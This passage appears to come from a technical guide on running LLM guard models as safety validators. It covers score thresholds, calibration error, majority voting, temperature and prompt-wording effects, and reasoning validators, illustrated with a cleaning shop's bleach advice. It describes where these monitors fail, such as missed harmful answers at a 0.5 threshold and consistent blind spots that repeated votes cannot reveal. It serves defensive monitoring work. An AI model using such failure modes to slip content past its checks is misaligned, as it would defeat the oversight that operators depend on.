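At temperature zero, a validator returns "unsafe" whether it gave that word a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. An operator can distinguish these cases by reading the probability and comparing it with a threshold. If the supplier doesn't return probabilities, the operator can sample several verdicts at a higher temperature and count them.

### Setting a threshold

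The software computes the score from the logits of the two labels without sampling a token, so there is no random choice for temperature to affect. If the serving software applies temperature before it returns probabilities, the operator should leave it at 1, because any other value will change the scores. Greedy decoding between the two labels gives the same verdicts as thresholding the score at 0.5.

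With a score, the operator can set the threshold to get the false positive rate they want. Suppose the cleaning shop wants to block no more than 0.1% of harmless answers. It can score 100,000 harmless answers and set the threshold at the 100th-highest score. With only 1,000 answers, the threshold would depend on a single answer, so a target this low needs a large sample. Greedy decoding fixes the threshold at 0.5, which in the invented counts used earlier blocked 19 of 950 harmless answers, or 2%.

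A threshold of 0.5 can make a good validator look useless. Lek and colleagues tested guard models on roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers. The smallest version of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, scored 0.91 out of 1 on a measure of how well it ranks texts across all thresholds, but its F1 score at 0.5 was only 0.26. Flagging every answer would have given about 0.67, so the model must have missed most of the harmful ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more.

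*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, similarly reports that F1 scores for a larger ShieldGemma and for Llama Guard 3 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1. A general-purpose Gemma model not trained as a guard flagged too much at every threshold, and moving the threshold hardly changed its results. A score is therefore useful only if the validator's scores are spread out enough for the threshold to separate them.

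Batching can shift scores slightly, so thresholded scores are not perfectly repeatable either. With a threshold of 0.8, shifts as large as those in the small Qwen model from the previous section would change the result mainly for texts scoring between about 0.73 and 0.85. The shop could have a person check texts in that range.

Some services don't return probabilities. When Inan and colleagues compared moderation services in 2023, OpenAI's returned a probability for each category of harm, but Microsoft's Azure service returned only a whole number from 0 to 6, which left an operator six possible thresholds. An operator can instead ask a language model to state its confidence, but *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, 2026) found that token probabilities work substantially better when false positives have to be rare.

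*CorrectGuard* (2026) describes another option for guard models that return only a verdict, which is to have a separate model estimate how likely each verdict is to be correct. In every pairing of guard and estimator, verdicts with higher estimates were correct more often, so an operator could send the ones with the lowest estimates to a person.

### What a score of 0.8 means

A validator is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are harmful. The shop doesn't need calibration to hit a false-positive target on its own data, because only the order of the scores matters there. It does need calibration to work out a threshold from the cost of each error. If a miss costs *M* and a false positive costs *F*, blocking a text with score *s* is worthwhile when

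*s* × *M* > (1 − *s*) × *F*, or *s* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive, the threshold should be 0.1, provided that about 10% of the texts scoring 0.1 are harmful. If only 2% of them are, a threshold of 0.1 is too low.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort verdicts into groups by confidence, which is the probability of the label the model chose. (A text with a score of 0.31 gets the verdict "safe" with confidence 0.69.) They then compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

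error = Σ (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose 60% of verdicts have an average confidence of 0.97 and are right 85% of the time, while the other 40% have an average confidence of 0.70 and are right 65% of the time. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.092, or 9.2%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 test collections. None had an average calibration error below 11%. Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence and were wrong more often than that confidence implied.

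Lek and colleagues tested newer models in 2026, and five of their results appear below. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, compares the probability of the text given the label "unsafe" with its probability given the label "safe", so its score depends on every token in the text and not just on one verdict token.

| Guard model | Average error over seven collections | Lowest on one collection | Highest on one collection |
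|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 3.3% | 65.4% |

The differences between collections are larger than most differences between models. Granite Guardian's worst result, for example, was on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito. A developer's published calibration figure may therefore be a poor guide to calibration on the shop's own traffic.

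Calibration also depends on which model wrote the text. Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 2 on ten models' answers to jailbreak attacks. Its calibration error was 5.8% on answers from a Qwen model and 39.4% on answers from a Zephyr model. The shop should therefore check calibration on answers from its own generator.

The meaning of a score also depends on how common harmful text is. Suppose a validator is calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, and the texts scoring about 0.9 include nine harmful ones for every harmless one. In traffic where one text in 1,000 is harmful, that ratio becomes 9 to 999, so fewer than 1% of the texts with that score are harmful. This assumes the harmful and harmless texts are otherwise like those in the test set.

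An operator can sometimes improve calibration without retraining the validator by dividing its logits by a number fitted to labelled examples. This uses the temperature formula again, here to correct scores. It doesn't change which label is more probable, so verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, used this method to reduce the calibration error of a new guard model, ResponseGuard, from 4.3% to 1.5%. Liu and colleagues got weaker results when they fitted the number on one collection and applied it to others. Llama Guard 3's average calibration error on responses fell only from 24.0% to 22.0%, and another model's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

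Scores can also help an operator decide which texts need a second check. When Na had ResponseGuard set aside the half of its cases with the lowest confidence, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. *SafeLens* (2026) similarly uses a confidence threshold to decide which video clips go from a fast first stage to a slower second one.

A threshold chosen for one kind of input may not suit another. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that confidence scores from a guard model without calibration training were not stable when the input changed, for example from ordinary chats to the actions of AI agents. Such a model can seem accurate because it decides only a few easy cases and leaves the rest undecided, which is expensive if people have to review them.

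### Counting votes

To decide by vote, the shop runs the validator several times at a temperature above zero and takes the more common verdict. If the probability of "unsafe" is 0.6, the chance that at least three of five votes are "unsafe" is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683.

Five votes therefore give the more probable label 68% of the time, compared with 60% for one, at five times the cost. Reaching 95% would take about 65 votes. Two rounds of five votes would still disagree 43% of the time, compared with 48% for two single verdicts. Voting works much better on clearer cases, and at a probability of 0.9, a majority of five gives the more probable label 99% of the time.

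If a validator answers with one token and the operator can read the probability it assigns to "unsafe", the operator has no reason to collect repeated votes. The share of "unsafe" votes only estimates that probability. With five votes and a true probability of 0.6, the estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so it could easily be 0.4 or 0.8.

If the probabilities are hidden, the shop can use the share of "unsafe" votes as a rough score. Five votes allow only five thresholds, from one "unsafe" vote to five, which is too few to meet a target such as a 0.1% refusal rate. If a single "unsafe" vote were enough to block a text, the shop would block 84% of texts with a 0.31 probability of an "unsafe" vote, such as the bleach advice, but also 41% of those with a probability of 0.1.

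When a validator gives grades, the operator can average them instead of taking the most common one. Suppose five runs grade the risk of an answer as 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 means very dangerous. The most common grade is 1, which hides the two 5s. The average is 2.6, which reflects them, but five moderate grades could give the same average, so the operator should also keep the individual grades.

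### Temperature, wording and ties

Lowering the temperature makes repeated votes agree, but the verdict may still depend on how the operator worded the prompt. Feng, Meng and colleagues separated these two kinds of variation in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026). They had Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B choose the better of two answers in 40 comparisons, using 48 prompts that asked for the same judgement in different words. Each model judged each pair four times per prompt in each order, at temperatures of 1, 0.2 and 0.

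Two Qwen verdicts with the same prompt and order disagreed about 35% of the time at temperature 1 and 0.6% of the time at temperature zero. But lowering the temperature to zero increased the variation due to wording nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. (This is the average squared distance between the verdict probabilities for one wording and those for all wordings together, corrected for chance.) Gemma changed in the same directions but by much less. The researchers confirmed both increases on 320 new comparisons and with 24 new prompts.

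For example, suppose one wording gives the first answer a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.4. At temperature 1, two verdicts disagree 48% of the time if they use the same wording and 52% if they use different ones, so changing the wording hardly affects how often they disagree. At temperature zero, the first wording always picks the first answer and the second always picks the other, so two verdicts disagree exactly when their wordings differ.

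Qwen's single verdicts with different wordings agreed more often at temperature zero (71%) than at temperature 1 (57%). But the disagreement that remained at zero came mostly from the wording and the order of the answers, so an operator who repeats one prompt at that temperature would not detect it.

Feng and colleagues also tested votes made up of two prompts, each in both orders. At temperature zero, the share of Qwen's votes that split two to two rose from 19% to 39%. In 905 of the 929 ties that the researchers examined across several sets of comparisons, Qwen had chosen whichever answer came first in all four calls. Because each prompt was run in both orders, this consistent preference for the first answer gave each answer two votes.

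The effect on accuracy depended on how the researchers handled ties. They estimated that temperature zero lowered Qwen's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when a tie counted as no answer. The estimate became a gain of 8.0 points when they settled ties with a coin toss. Both estimates are uncertain, and the true effect could be zero in either case, but the 9.8-point gap between them is better established because it is half the increase in ties.

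On 120 further comparisons, the researchers used earlier measurements to choose between one call and a four-call vote for each combination of judge, temperature and tie rule. This scored 3.4 points higher on average than always voting, but only 0.9 points higher than always making one call. Voting costs four times as much as a single call, and it didn't reliably make the verdicts more accurate.

A safety validator judges one answer, so it has no second answer to swap with the first. An odd number of votes between "safe" and "unsafe" can't tie, but the shop still needs a rule for votes that return no readable verdict. Dependence on wording also matters for safety checks, and the shop can reduce it by giving each vote a differently worded version of its policy.

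Other methods use the whole distribution of verdicts instead of only the most common one. TrustJudge, for example, adds up the label probabilities over both orders of the answers. Feng and colleagues found that it improved accuracy and removed conflicts caused by the order. Some disagreement between prompts remained, and doubling the number of calls hardly changed it, because most of it came from the wording rather than chance.

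### Validators that reason first

A validator that writes out its reasoning complicates both methods. The probability it gives "unsafe" at the end depends on the reasoning it has just produced. If *x* is the text and *r* is one possible piece of reasoning, the validator's overall probability is

P(unsafe | *x*) = Σᵣ P(*r* | *x*) × P(unsafe | *x*, *r*).

The sum covers all the reasoning the model might have written, but a single run gives only one of its terms. Suppose the model's reasoning about "descaler today, bleach tomorrow" concludes 60% of the time that the advice is dangerous. The model may then give "unsafe" a probability of 0.99 after that conclusion and 0.01 after the opposite one. The overall probability of "unsafe" is about 0.6, but in a single run the shop would see only 0.99 or 0.01.

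In GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter guard model that reasons about text and images, Na found that 99.8% of these final scores were at 0 or 1. When Na allowed false positives on only 1% of harmless inputs, the model kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones. If more than 1% of harmless inputs score exactly 1, no threshold can block the harmful inputs that also score 1 and stay within that limit.

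Averaging the scores from several runs would recover the overall probability, but it might not help this model much. Na sampled its reasoning five times at a moderate temperature and found that two runs gave different verdicts on only 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images. For most inputs, the average would therefore be as extreme as a single score. Na compared the model with ResponseGuard, which doesn't reason, and tested no other reasoning guard.

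Reasoning had a larger effect on repeatability in Feng and colleagues' experiments. When they let Gemma reason for up to 1,024 tokens on 32 comparisons, the rate at which two runs disagreed rose from 1.3% to 9.3%. Its verdicts also seemed closer to the correct answers on average, so the operator may have to choose between accuracy and repeatability.

For safety checks, whether to use reasoning may depend on how many false positives the operator can accept. Chegini found that reasoning improved overall accuracy, but the same models did better without it when false positives had to be very rare. Combining the two modes recovered the strengths of both. A shop could score every answer without reasoning and use reasoning only for the unclear ones.

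Running a reasoning validator at temperature zero doesn't solve the problem, because the validator still follows only one line of reasoning. This setting may also cause repetition like that in Ayyagari's pilot test, so an operator should check the developer's recommended sampling settings first.

Averaging several runs is expensive. At the invented prices used earlier, one run of the small guard model with 400 tokens of reasoning costs $610 per million exchanges, so five runs per exchange would cost $3,050. If the software can reuse its processing of the input across runs and the supplier charges for that processing only once, the total falls to $2,250.

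### Comparing the three methods

The table below assumes the shop's small guard model, with two labels and no reasoning.

| | Verdict at temperature zero | Thresholded score | Majority of five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | High, except near a score of 0.5 | High, except near the chosen threshold | High on clear texts, but poor on borderline ones |
| Information about doubt | None | The score, if it is calibrated | The vote count, in steps of one fifth |
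| Control over false positives | None | Fine | Coarse |
| Cost per million exchanges | $210 | About $200 | $1,050, or $250 if all five share one reading of the input |
| Access needed | A temperature setting | Token probabilities | Only the written verdict, if it varies between runs |

A thresholded score is the best choice when the shop can read the guard model's probabilities. Temperature zero is a reasonable fallback if the supplier returns only a label and the shop is satisfied with the error rates at a threshold of 0.5. Repeated votes are most useful when the supplier hides the probabilities or the validator reasons before it answers. The shop can save money by taking extra votes only on texts where the first two disagree.

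### Errors that every vote repeats

A majority vote, like greedy decoding, helps only on texts where the validator is already more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one. A single sampled verdict blocks the bleach advice 31% of the time, a majority of five blocks it 18% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost never blocks it.

Repeated votes also don't remove biases that affect every run. For example, asking Qwen 3 8B again with the answers in the same order would mostly repeat the position bias that Norman and colleagues found. Swapping the order or rewording the prompt can cancel errors that depend on those details, but not errors that the model makes with every order and wording.

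Suppose the validator has no information that "pure lemon power" contains acid, and assigns a probability of 0.001 to "unsafe" when an answer recommends mixing it with bleach. All five votes will then be "safe" 99.5% of the time, and in those cases neither the majority nor the average will show any uncertainty.
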